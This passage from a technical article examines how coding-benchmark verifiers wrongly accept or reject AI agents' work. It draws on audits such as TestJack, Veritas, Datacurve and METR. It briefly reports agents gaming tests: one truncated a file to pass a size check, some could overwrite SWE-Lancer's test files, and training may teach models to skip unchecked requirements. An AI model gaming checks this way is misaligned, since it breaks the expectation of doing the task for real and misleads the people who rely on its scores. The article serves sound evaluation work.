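| Least number of passes on broken tasks at 80.3% | 56 | 105 |
| Broken tasks with mainly low-coverage tests | about 30 | about 69 |
| Least number of passes on tasks with other flaws | about 26 | about 36 |

These are minimums, and each sound task that the model failed would raise them by one. Low-coverage tests, which let incomplete work through, can explain only some of the passes. Even if the model passed every task with low-coverage tests, at least 26 to 36 passes would still be on tasks where the tests were too strict or the description was incomplete or misleading.

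A strict test rejects correct solutions that differ from the reference solution in some detail, but a model may still pass by guessing that detail, remembering the original code or finding it online. Zhang and colleagues give an example from pandas, a data analysis library. The task is to deprecate a certain kind of input. The issue does not include the wording of the warning, but the test requires the exact original sentence. All eight attempts in one batch added a warning. The two that passed reproduced the original sentence, and four others failed only because they worded it differently.

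Such tasks can also reward work that nobody requested. For a task from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing, the tests cover a second function not mentioned in the issue. Of 40 attempts that Zhang and colleagues recorded during training, 30 made the requested change and failed, and the only one that passed went beyond the request. A flawed task can therefore lower one model's score and raise another's, so subtracting 30 points from the maximum does not give a reliable ceiling.

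### How often the tests demand something unstated

OpenAI did not list every requirement missing from the descriptions, but a later revision of SWE-bench Pro gives a more detailed count. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, checked all 731 public tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89. Some of the team work for Scale AI, which built the original benchmark. The 480 repaired or discarded tasks make up 66% of the public set, compared with OpenAI's figure of 30%. However, for 223 of them the only task-specific change was to the files that run and score the tests, so the 66% is not a measure of how many tasks were unfair.

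In 141 tasks (19%), the main defect was an unstated requirement. Dan and colleagues repaired 119 of them and discarded 22. In another 15 tasks, the description contradicted the tests. Most repairs were short additions, such as an exact value, the order of some results or a function's inputs. Dan and colleagues made most of these additions in a final review of the whole set, so not all of them were to tasks that models were failing.

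In one audit, a language model compared each task description with the tests and the reference solution. In another, strong agents attempted every task, and a model examined each failure to see whether the agent or the task was responsible. The second audit found 39 flawed or suspect tasks that the first had missed. A mismatch may become visible only when an able agent writes a sensible solution that nobody anticipated and the tests reject it. That may be one reason the 2024 screening of SWE-bench missed so many flaws.

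Zhang and colleagues required the same kind of evidence in their audit of SWE-Gym. Claude and GPT models read every assertion (a single check within a test) and flagged those that might reject correct work. Coding agents then wrote repairs that followed the issue but differed from the reference solution in the flagged detail. A task counted as flawed if its tests rejected a repair that a model judged to be a reasonable reading of the issue. Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) met this standard. About half of these tasks involved behaviour that the issue did not request. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth, and a task could have more than one problem.

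The 55% does not apply to SWE-bench Pro, because SWE-Gym mostly uses the original issues, without the requirements that SWE-bench Pro's builders added. A single unfair assertion was enough to count a task as flawed. The result also depends on the models' judgement of what is reasonable. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 flagged assertions without seeing the verdicts, and in 33 cases both agreed that the issue and the code did not settle what the assertion tested.

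If unstated requirements cause every model to fail the same tasks, all scores fall but the ranking stays the same. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) tested three models on 131 SWE-bench Pro tasks after removing the requirements added by the benchmark's builders, then tested them again with the names and other interface details that the tests relied on. GPT 5.6 Luna rose from 77 solved tasks to 91 and stayed far ahead. DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 11 to 17 and MiniMax M2.5 from 8 to 20, so these two swapped places. The swap could be chance, because each model had one attempt per task and the two were only three tasks apart both times. When many of the tasks are flawed, the order of two models with similar scores is not reliable.

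### Repairing a task without giving away the answer

The simplest repair is to add the missing requirement to the description. Dan and colleagues' rule was that the description must state any behaviour a hidden test checks, but not how the reference solution achieves it. One task asks for a scan of the applications installed on a Mac. When the software can't read an application's name, it has to use the name of the application's folder. The test required "Sample", but agents that followed the original description reported "Sample.app". Dan and colleagues added that the software should remove the ".app" ending, and all five systems they ran then solved the task, which none had solved before.

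To check such a repair, they gave the new description to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. They accepted the repair only if this engineer's code passed the hidden tests. If a test depended on incidental details of the reference solution, they discarded the task, because a description that made the test fair would also have given the solution away. The review of suspected flaws took 23 engineers 404 hours.

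Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 tasks in the new version (99.4%). Flaws in the tasks had evidently held scores down, but better descriptions can't account for all of the improvement, because Dan and colleagues also repaired faulty graders and removed 89 tasks. They acknowledge that models may have memorised some of the public solutions. The repaired benchmark is fairer, but the full set barely separates the strongest models.

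A longer description can also reveal part of the solution. One original task told the agent to change the error handling around a specific call in a specific function. Dan and colleagues replaced this with a statement of which error the application should report, leaving the agent to find the right place in the code. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* describes a task that adds a function to Ansible, a tool for managing computers. The function chooses a language setting, and the tests depend on its name, file and inputs. A fuller hint also gives the shell command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise, and is thirteen times as long.

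*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* measured the effect of such hints on 68 SWE-bench Pro tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 10.3% with no hints, 22.1% with the names alone, and 29.4% with names, files and inputs. When the hints also described what the code should do, it solved 72.1%. There was only one attempt per task, and the last figure needs caution because another run with nominally the same information in a different layout reached only 27.9%. A language model wrote these descriptions from the reference solution, imitating SWE-bench Pro's human-written ones, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the real descriptions give away. It does show that a higher score after a repair may come from clearer requirements, leaked answers or just presentation.

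To limit the leak, *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* proposes revealing a new name only if the solution defines it and the tests use it, or the tests define it and the solution uses it. On the 131 tasks, this disclosed an average of 1.2 names per task, compared with 17.2 when imitating SWE-bench Pro's approach. With the shorter list, GPT 5.6 Luna's solve rate was only slightly lower (69.5%, compared with 72.5%), but DeepSeek's fell further, from 22.1% to 13.0%. The rule would fix the pylint task, where the only obstacle was a name. It would not help with SymPy's two undescribed issues or the exact wording of scikit-learn's warning.

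Task descriptions are hard to repair automatically. Zhang and colleagues had language models write the missing requirements for SWE-Gym tasks, and accepted a repair only if two models found no leaked solution and the task then passed the full audit again. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs succeeded. The Qwen model solved the repaired tasks an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts than it had before the repairs. For one task, adding one sentence raised the number of passes from zero to seven.

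Another option is to loosen the test instead of changing the description. In a task from *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less common programming languages, the software had to accept text in a new format as well as an old one. The tests also required it to convert old-format text to the new format before storing it, which the description didn't mention. The builders changed the tests to check that the software processed the old format, regardless of how it stored the text, and three solutions by Claude Opus that had previously failed now passed. They also hid parts of the description in 56 of their 202 tasks because those parts hinted at the implementation.

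Dan and colleagues refuse to loosen tests, arguing that this changes what the benchmark measures. Their caution makes sense for an established benchmark whose old scores people still want to compare. For a new benchmark, loosening a test that enforces an arbitrary choice is often the better repair because it gives the agent no hint. The builder must then check that the looser test still catches wrong solutions.

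Builders who write tasks from scratch can avoid much of this by deriving the description and the tests from the same source. In *Multi-step SWE*, some verifiers compare the agent's program with an existing one whose behaviour is documented, such as the standard version of the database SQLite. Any check on the source code must enforce a rule stated in the instruction, such as which programming language to use. The agent also gets public checks to confirm that it has understood the task. In most tasks, the verifier grades the work on different, hidden inputs, so the agent can't simply fit its code to the public checks.

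## Writing tests that reject wrong solutions

One SWE-bench Pro task, from the open-source forum software NodeBB, asks the agent to let people register with an invitation but no email address. Both of the task's tests supply an email address, so neither checks the main requirement. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, gives this example from an audit of 100 random tasks, in which lenient tests were the most common fault. Lenient tests produce false positives, which are easier to overlook than the failures caused by over-strict tests because benchmark builders tend to investigate failures but not passes.

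### How grading errors distort a score

Let $t$ be the share of a model's attempts that are really correct. The verifier rejects some correct attempts, and their share of all correct attempts is the false-negative rate, $f_n$. It also accepts some wrong attempts, and their share of all wrong attempts is the false-positive rate, $f_p$. The published score adds up the correct attempts that pass and the wrong ones that pass:

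$$\text{observed} = t\,(1 - f_n) + (1 - t)\,f_p$$

Suppose a benchmark's tests reject 20% of correct solutions (false negatives) and accept 5% of wrong ones (false positives). A model that solves 40% of the tasks gets 32 points from correct solutions and 3 from wrong ones, for a score of 35%. A model that solves 80% gets 64 points from correct solutions and 1 from wrong ones, for a score of 65%. The measured gap between the models is 30 points, although the real gap is 40.

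Rearranging the formula shows why:

$$\text{observed} = f_p + t\,(1 - f_n - f_p)$$

With these rates, a perfect model scores 80% and one that is always wrong scores 5%, so every difference between two models shrinks to three quarters of its real size. A model that is right 20% of the time gets an accurate score, while weaker models score too high and stronger ones too low.

All this assumes that the verifier's error rates are the same for every model, but they can differ. Suppose the verifier never rejects a correct solution. Model A is right 60% of the time, and its mistakes are so obvious that only 5% of them pass, so it scores 62%. Model B is right 50% of the time, but its wrong attempts look finished and 30% of them pass, so it scores 65% and ranks above Model A.

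### Datacurve's audit of two verifiers

In May 2026, Datacurve compared the verifiers of SWE-bench Pro with those of its own benchmark, DeepSWE. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from each and had ten model configurations attempt every task three times, for about 900 attempts per benchmark. A language model then independently judged whether each attempt had solved the problem.

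| Verdict that the judge disagreed with | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepted a wrong attempt | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| Verifier rejected a correct attempt | 24% | 1.1% |

VentureBeat also reports that about 32% of all verdicts on SWE-bench Pro were wrong. If that total is right, the 8.5% and 24% are shares of all attempts, since they add up to 32.5%. The 24% would then not be the false-negative rate in the formula, which is the share of correct attempts that the verifiers rejected. If the two figures were the error rates for wrong and for correct attempts, the overall error rate would have to lie between them.

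By the judge's count, the SWE-bench Pro verifiers wrongly accepted 8.5% of all attempts and wrongly rejected 24%. If they accepted half of the attempts overall, the share of correct attempts would be 50 − 8.5 + 24 = 65.5%. The verifiers would then have rejected about 37% of correct attempts (24/65.5) and accepted about 25% of incorrect ones (8.5/34.5). At these rates, a real difference of ten points between two models would show up as about four. Grading errors may therefore partly explain why the same models' scores spread over about 30 points on SWE-bench Pro and 70 on DeepSWE, although the tasks also differ in difficulty.

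Datacurve has an interest in the result, and its judge was an AI model. The write-up of Shi's talk notes that Datacurve's later technical report describes the figures as disagreement between the verifier and the judge, which is not the same as a true error rate. If both miss the same defect, they agree and the audit counts no error.

### Writing new tests for attempts that passed

A harder check is to take each accepted attempt and try to prove it wrong. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, did this for 4,487 accepted attempts by recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models on five coding benchmarks. Their system, TestJack, uses two agents. The first, based on GPT-5.5, carries out most of the audit:

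1. It sets up three copies of the software: one with the attempt, one with the reference solution and one with no change. Any official test that passes on the unchanged copy is no evidence that the attempt did the job.
2. It splits the task description into separate requirements and notes which of them the official tests cover and which the attempt appears to meet.
3. It searches the attempt for weak points, such as code that the official tests never run or expected answers written directly into the program.
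4. For each suspected violation, it writes a new test. The test must pass with the reference solution and fail with the attempt.

A second agent then compares each new test with the task description, without using the reference solution to infer what the task requires. It discards any test that checks for something the description doesn't require. If at least one test remains, the attempt counts as refuted.

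The method needs both the description and the reference solution. A model that writes tests from the description alone may get the expected answer wrong. Tests based on the reference solution alone may reject solutions that differ from it harmlessly. Yao and colleagues cite PatchDiff, an earlier tool that compared agents' changes with those written by humans. Reviewers could confirm only 28.6% of the differing changes they examined as incorrect.

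One refuted attempt concerns Navidrome, a music server. The task was to record the image files belonging to each album, and the first requirement was a new database column to store their paths. The benchmark runs a single test, which checks that a folder scan finds `cover.jpg`. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the scan and added the corresponding field to the program's album record, but never created the column, so the program had nowhere to save the paths. TestJack's test ran Navidrome's database setup and looked for the column. Navidrome already had tests that would have failed with the error "no such column", but the benchmark doesn't run them.

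TestJack refuted 1,545 of the 4,487 accepted attempts, or 34.4%. This lowered the overall pass rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

| Benchmark | All attempts | Accepted | Refuted | Refuted share of accepted | Pass rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
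| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | 85 | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | 79 | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| Total | 8,862 | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

DeepSWE accounts for 80% of the refutations. On the other four benchmarks combined, TestJack refuted 305 of 1,639 accepted attempts (18.6%). SWE-bench Verified probably does well because its tasks are small. When a repair takes two lines and the bug report is short, there are few requirements for an agent to miss or an auditor to check.

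TestJack examines only passes, so it removes false positives but leaves every false negative in place, and the lower pass rates should not be read as estimates of the true ones. On SWE-bench Pro, where Datacurve's judge found far more wrongly rejected attempts than wrongly accepted ones, the true rate could be above the original 51.4%. The refutations also depend partly on a model's judgement. Running a test proves that the attempt and the reference solution behave differently, but the second agent must decide whether the task required the reference solution's behaviour.

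### Trying known wrong solutions

TestJack needs attempts to examine, but a builder can test a verifier before running any model by giving it solutions known to be wrong. The simplest is to do nothing, which passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks in the audit by Zhu and colleagues, because on impossible requests the verifier checked that the booking database was unchanged at the end. In another 2% of the airline tasks, the verifier only searched the agent's reply for specific text from the database, so an agent could pass by printing the entire database. An agent that did nothing else could therefore score 40%, compared with 35% for the agent based on GPT-4o.

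Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of flaws in several other benchmarks in their audit:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Paid programming jobs | Agents can overwrite the test files | Up to 100% with no task solved |
| KernelBench | Fast code for graphics chips | Test inputs vary in their values but not in shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
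| WebArena | Using websites | Verifier ignores wrong extra text and accepts some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Using a computer | Verifier relies on web pages that have since changed | 28 points too low |

Doing nothing is a crude test, and a verifier that catches it may still accept work that is nearly finished. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tried subtler mistakes. They had built a system, Veritas, that writes verifiers automatically, and they wanted to compare its verdicts with those of established benchmarks. First they had to find out which of the established verdicts they could trust. For each task, they assembled a set of solutions, including the reference solution, an empty attempt and *near-misses*, which fall just short of a correct solution. They then applied up to five checks:

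- The verifier accepts the reference solution.
- It accepts at least one solution in the set and rejects at least one.
- If someone deletes one of the verifier's checks, its verdict on at least one solution changes.
- A person examines every unexpected verdict and decides whether the solution or the verifier is at fault.
- Three repeated runs give the same verdicts.

The third check is to remove part of the verifier and see whether any verdict changes. If no verdict changes, no solution in the set tests that part.

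τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, still had the old problem. On 23 of its 146 airline and banking tasks, an agent that did nothing got full marks. On another 33, the verifier rejected the empty attempt but accepted at least one near-miss, such as a run with one necessary step left out. On those 33 tasks it caught only 53% of the near-misses on average.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues checked DeepSWE's tests by removing one block of changed lines at a time from each task's reference solution. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of the incomplete versions still got full marks. When they removed single lines instead, an incomplete version got full marks on 50 tasks, and on at least 18 of these the missing line was only a comment or documentation. Some of the removed blocks may also have contained nothing the task required, such as documentation or tidying, so although they count all 36 tasks as defects,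 these are better treated as tasks that a person should check.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues altered Terminal-Bench 4.0's reference scripts by cutting them short or damaging their output, for instance by multiplying the first number in a file by 1.1. The tests accepted 44 of 133 altered versions. People checked these 44 and found that 34 still met every requirement, often because the cut had removed something harmless. The other ten, from six tasks, were wrong. The researchers report this as six of 66 tasks, but they could test only 33, because the reference solutions for the rest failed or gave no verdict in their setup. The rate among tested tasks was therefore 18%, not 9%.

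The worst examples came from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, where running counterexamples revealed faults in 27 of the 82 tasks audited. In one task, which requires an analysis of survival times, the verifier searches the analysis script for five text patterns but never runs it. The verifier gave full marks to a solution that had replaced the survival times with random numbers.

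### Choosing inputs that expose mistakes

A test can run the relevant code and still miss a mistake if a correct program and a wrong one give the same output for the test's input. For example, the ReLU function, common in machine learning, returns zero for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A test that uses only negative numbers would accept a program that always returns zero.

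Yao and colleagues found a similar weakness in a SWE-bench Pro task for Open Library. When the software moves readers' notes from one book record to another, a note can clash with one already there. The software must keep both notes, count the clash as a failure and still move the notes that don't clash. The official test has only one note, which clashes, so the correct count is one. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that cancels the whole move after any clash and always reports one failure. Adding a second clashing note to the test would have caught the fixed count, and adding a note that doesn't clash would have caught the cancelled move.

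The description contains the phrase "one failure", so the model may have misread it, and Yao and colleagues make no claim about its intent. An example from DeepSWE is harder to explain as a misreading. In a task for wazero, which runs programs in the WebAssembly format, a test compared the lengths of two compressed files. An agent cut the end off one file to make it shorter and included a code comment about forcing it to be smaller. This made the file invalid, which the test would have caught if it had also tried to decompress it.

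Requests with several parts need a test for each part. According to VentureBeat, about two thirds of the requirements that Claude models missed on DeepSWE were cases where the model implemented one of two parallel features and left out the other. For example, it might make a function work when called normally but not when called asynchronously, where the program continues without waiting for the result. A test that covered only the implemented feature would accept this incomplete solution.

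Some tasks have no known answer to test against, but the builder can often create one. In a task from TB-Science, a collection of scientific tasks, the agent writes a program that locates damage in a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. The agent's starting files include a placeholder program that always returns the centre of the plate. One model-written verifier ran the agent's program on signals from an undamaged plate and checked only that it returned a point on the plate, so the placeholder passed. Veritas wrote a verifier that altered the signals to imitate damage at three chosen points and required the program to locate each one to within 3 cm. All three points were 5.7 cm from the centre, so the placeholder failed.

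Builders who have a model write their verifiers should also watch for verifiers that reject correct solutions. On Terminal-Bench, the verifiers that Veritas wrote from the task alone accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. The benchmark's own verifiers more often erred by accepting wrong solutions.

### Why the audits of DeepSWE disagree

Datacurve reported that its verifiers almost never accept wrong work, while Yao and colleagues refuted nearly half of the attempts those verifiers had accepted. Part of the contrast comes from dividing by different totals:

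| Audit of DeepSWE | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Datacurve | Wrongly accepted attempts, as a share of all attempts | 0.3% |
| TestJack | The same | 19.9% |
| TestJack | Wrongly accepted attempts, as a share of accepted attempts | 43.5% |
| Veritas | Tasks that accept an incomplete reference solution | 34% |

The Veritas result is about tasks tested with artificial solutions. A verifier may have a flaw that no agent's attempt ever triggers, so 34% of tasks could have weak verifiers even if hardly any real attempts benefited. The result is therefore compatible with either of the other audits.

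That still leaves a gap between 0.3% and 19.9%. In a sample of about 900 attempts, those rates mean roughly three wrong passes and 180, so chance can't explain the gap. Datacurve's sample included weaker models, which pass less often and so have fewer passes that could be wrong, but that accounts for only a small part of it. The benchmark version doesn't explain it either. Yao and colleagues audited version 1.0, and the changes Shi lists for version 1.1 concern security, the format of results and the project's history, with no added tests for missed requirements.

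The most likely explanation is that the two audits looked for different things. Datacurve's judge decided whether an attempt solved the problem. TestJack's agent ran code to look for any requirement the attempt had missed, and one was enough to count the attempt as wrong. In one DeepSWE task, the agent had to add a new way of storing cookies to httpx, a Python library for web requests. The task description says it must work wherever the library accepts cookies. Nine of the 42 accepted attempts worked when a programmer set the cookies once for all requests, but crashed when the cookies were set for a single request. A judge reading several hundred lines of otherwise good code could easily have called the task solved.

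The large disagreement is specific to DeepSWE. On SWE-bench Pro, TestJack's wrong passes come to 15.0% of all attempts, less than twice Datacurve's 8.5%. A stricter standard alone would probably produce a similar difference on both benchmarks. DeepSWE's changes are much longer, which gives agents more to miss and makes it harder for a judge to spot what is missing.

TestJack may also be too strict. Yao and colleagues tried a version that audits only a few attempts per task and runs every resulting test on all the other attempts. It refuted 1,822 accepted DeepSWE attempts, but the full audit had refuted only about 900 of them. If only the attempts that both versions refuted were wrong passes, they would still be 14% of all attempts, far more than Datacurve found. The 0.3% therefore can't be taken as DeepSWE's false-positive rate. The benchmark's verifiers seem to catch most plainly wrong attempts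 but miss many that leave out a detail.

### When the task description is to blame

Some of those details are missing because the description never made them clear. One DeepSWE task concerns Textual, a library for building programs that run in a text window. When new lines arrive in a log, the view should stay where the user has scrolled to, and the program needs a new flag, `is_following_end`, which the description doesn't define. In the reference solution, the flag is true only if the view is at the end of the log and automatic scrolling is on, but in all 30 accepted attempts it is true whenever the view is at the end. These versions differ only when automatic scrolling is off, which the description doesn't cover. A test for that case fails all 30 attempts, although none of them contradicts the description.

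Yao and colleagues use a rule to separate such cases from real mistakes:

- If the description states the requirement, every attempt that violates it is wrong, however many models miss it.
- If the requirement is only implied but at least half of the models meet it, the attempts that violate it are wrong. The other models have shown that a reader can infer it.
- If the requirement is only implied and more than half of the models miss it, the description is at fault and the attempts stand.

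A model counts as missing the requirement if most of its accepted attempts miss it. By this rule, the descriptions of 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks have at least one such gap.

The first part of the rule is sound. The nine httpx attempts broke a stated requirement, and they would still be wrong if every model had made the same mistake. The other two parts are weaker, because they use the models under test to decide what a reader could reasonably infer. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that training may teach models to skip requirements they understand, since a model gets no reward for work that the tests don't check. The rule would then treat a failing the models share as a flaw in the description. The verdict could also change when better models arrive, even if the task stayed the same.

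A better way to check whether a requirement is implied is to ask engineers who have seen the description and the code, but not the reference solution, how the software must behave. If they agree, the agent should have known too. If they disagree, the description needs to be fixed, which in the Textual task would mean adding one sentence that defines the flag.

### Checking a verifier step by step

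1. *Run the reference solution.* It should pass at least three times in a row, in the same environment that the agents will use. Zhang, Bai and colleagues dropped two SWE-bench Verified tasks because the verdicts changed between identical runs.

2. *Run nothing.* Submit the untouched starting files and an empty reply, and find out why if either passes. If the right response to a task is to refuse, the verifier must look for something that an idle agent would not produce, such as a message telling the customer why the ticket can't be changed.

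3. *Run near-misses.* Remove one part of the reference solution at a time, change a number slightly, or implement only one of two requested features. Include a few correct solutions that differ from the reference solution, so that the tests don't become too strict. A person should look at every surprising verdict, since most of the damaged solutions that Terminal-Bench accepted turned out to be correct.

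4. *Read transcripts.* Go through a sample of real attempts, both accepted and rejected, and compare each final change with the list of requirements. The transcript also shows whether the agent did the work or copied an answer. Tests written in advance are no substitute for this step. On three of the benchmarks, Yao and colleagues added tests to each task before looking at any attempt, and these caught only 13.4% of the attempts that the full audit refuted. Judging by their cost figures, the full audit came to about $9 per accepted attempt, so even a small team could afford a sample.

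5. *Re-grade.* Turn each confirmed mistake into a new test, make sure that the reference solution passes it, and run it on the stored attempts of every model. Correct the wrongly rejected attempts as well, and publish the results under a new version number, because the old scores are no longer comparable.

If re-grading everything is too expensive, the builder can estimate the two error rates from the sample and solve the formula for the true score:

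$$t = \frac{\text{observed} - f_p}{1 - f_n - f_p}$$

With the rates from the first example, an observed score of 35% corresponds to a true score of (35 − 5)/0.75 = 40%. If the false-negative rate were 10% instead of 20%, the same observed score would correspond to a true score of about 35%. Because the estimate's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the rates, the builder should publish a range.

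## Grading code quality with rubrics, model judges and maintainers

A project's maintainers may reject a change that passes every test, for instance because it duplicates existing code or is hard to read. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how often this happens in a study published in March 2026. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, the testing tool pytest and the documentation tool Sphinx reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as in an ordinary review, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They either accepted it or requested revisions and gave a reason.

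They also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs, all of which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. A model could hardly be expected to do better, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted rate is 34%/0.68 = 50%.

Maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 34.9 points below the automatic score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterward. These gaps imply that roughly 57.6% of attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would accept 22.7%, or 33.4% after adjustment. METR says about half of the passing changes would not be merged, but the share is nearer 42% by the adjusted averages.

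The adjustment assumes that maintainers judge good agent code as strictly as good human code. It also depends on only 47 human repairs, so the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 80%. That would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points, which is large at either end. METR's margin of error does not include this uncertainty.

Strict reviewing doesn't explain the gap between automatic scores and maintainers' judgments either. The maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being ready to merge, and they put about 85% of the human fixes at least 80% of the way there. Even when METR applied that 80% threshold to the models' attempts, counting any that met it and passed the tests as a success, the models' adjusted scores were only about half their automatic ones.

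### Why the maintainers said no

Some of the rejected changes did not fix the reported problem or broke other code, and better tests could have caught these false positives. Others worked but were too verbose or ignored the project's standards. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing changes to be functionally wrong. Claude Opus 4 had an acceptance rate little better than its predecessor's, but more of its failures were only about quality. The maintainers judged GPT-5's code to be notably worse than the Anthropic models' code. Changes from two models with the same pass rate could therefore need quite different amounts of cleanup.

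METR found what it calls weak evidence that agents improve more slowly at writing acceptable code than at passing tests, although the study is sometimes read as having shown this. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the automatic score. The trend is also based on only five models, which is too few to support a firm conclusion.

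The five models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest is Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24 points may not apply to current models. METR used one harness and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Each agent got one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally revise a change after the first review. METR therefore does not conclude that agents are incapable of acceptable work, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The reviews were also somewhat artificial, since the maintainers could not run the projects' automatic checks and might have recognised an old repair. METR also deleted the agents' leftover debugging files and told the maintainers not to mind missing tests, both of which favoured the agents.

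### One wrongly rejected task in 27

METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every change that failed the tests. To check this assumption, it had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed, covering 27 tasks. They found a valid change for only one task (3.7%). OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, however, found flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it examined.

The difference arises mainly because OpenAI picked tasks that o3 had struggled with, so tasks with unfair tests were overrepresented. METR looked at single failures, and a model can fail a fair task once by making a mistake.

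The counts also differ because OpenAI included any task whose tests could reject a correct solution, while METR included only actual changes that the tests had rejected and a maintainer would approve. If an agent gets a flawed task wrong, the task still counts for OpenAI but not for METR. The maintainers refused nearly a third of the human repairs, so they may also have refused some working changes that the tests had rejected. With only 27 tasks, METR's own rate could be as high as 19%. The result supports METR's assumption for the purpose of its study, but it is no reason to think that the tests in SWE-bench Verified are fair.

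### Turning a maintainer's review into a rubric

Having maintainers review every attempt is too slow for a benchmark to repeat with each new model. FrontierCode, Cognition's benchmark, instead has maintainers write a weighted rubric in advance. Lu and colleagues divide the criteria into blockers and non-blockers. A *blocker* is a problem that would make the maintainer refuse the change, such as wrong behaviour, poor performance or edits to unrelated files. A *non-blocker* is a point of quality, such as readability, that would not necessarily prevent a merge.

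An attempt passes if it meets all the blockers. Its score also depends on the weights $w_i$ of the criteria, where $c_i$ is 1 if the attempt meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the attempt fails any blocker} \\[4pt] \dfrac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In practice, the blockers largely determine the score. In June 2026, Cognition (2026) reported a pass rate of 57.6% and a score of 53.8% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5 on all 150 tasks. If both figures come from the same runs, its passing attempts scored about 93% on average, and the non-blockers lowered its overall score by less than four points. A maintainer therefore affects the result far more by labelling a point of style a blocker than by giving it a heavy weight.

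Ordinary programs check some of the criteria and a language model checks others:

| What the rubric covers | How FrontierCode checks it | What gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The change does what was asked | Hidden tests, which a model may first adapt to the agent's code | Tests |
| The project still builds, meets its style rules and works as before | The project's own commands | Program |
| The agent's tests are meaningful | They must fail on the old code | Program |
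| The change is confined to the job | Limits on files and changed lines, and sometimes on where in a file the edits fall | Program, sometimes a model |
| The code is well written | A reading of the change against a written criterion | Model |

Adapting the tests deals with a problem that spoiled many SWE-bench tasks, such as the pylint task, whose tests required a function name that the task didn't state. Cognition's tool, mutagent, has a language model edit the tests or the software so that such names match, then runs the tests as usual. But if the model also changed the expected output to match what the agent's code produces, a wrong solution would pass. Builders who use this method should try it on solutions known to be wrong and read the edits.

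The check on the agent's own tests also has a gap when the task is to add a new feature. FrontierCode runs the tests on the original code and requires them to fail, because a useful test for a bug fails until the bug is fixed. This catches tests that would pass whatever the code does. But any test that calls a new function will fail on the old code, including one that never checks what the function returns. To find out whether the tests catch mistakes, a benchmark builder would also have to run them on faulty implementations of the feature.

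Grading these tests separately is still useful. *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark with several kinds of programming work, found that agents that fix Python bugs well may write tests poorly. The best result on writing C++ tests with SWE-Agent, a common harness, was 25.0%.

Limits on scope are easy to enforce, but they should allow solutions the maintainer didn't think of. A cap on changed lines can stop an agent from rewriting half a module to fix one function, but it would also penalize an agent that found and fixed a second instance of the bug.

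### Trying to fool the rubric

Before a task enters the benchmark, its author has to test its grading in what Lu and colleagues call a *hack report*. The author acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution. The author then writes a correct solution that differs from the reference solution, to check whether the rubric is too rigid. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, looks for other ways to pass with a bad solution.

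Unlike a set of tests, a rubric also has to rank acceptable solutions by quality. The author therefore writes four solutions of different quality, intended to get different scores between 0 and 100%. If a clumsy solution and a good one get the same score, the criteria or their weights need revising. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher then review the task. The researchers also solve a random sample of tasks themselves to check that the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

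These are good precautions against the faults described so far, including near-misses that many verifiers wrongly accept. But they don't show that a second maintainer of the same project would have written a similar rubric.

### Two patches that do the same thing

One FrontierCode task comes from jsonschema, a command-line tool written in C++. The tool prints warnings in many places, and the agent has to route them all through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, which adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the text to the standard error stream.

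Some warnings run over several lines. With the messages shortened and reworded, the maintainer wants them to look like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes all identifiers.\n"
              << "References may stop working.\n";
```

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote this instead:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes all identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "References may stop working.\n";
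```

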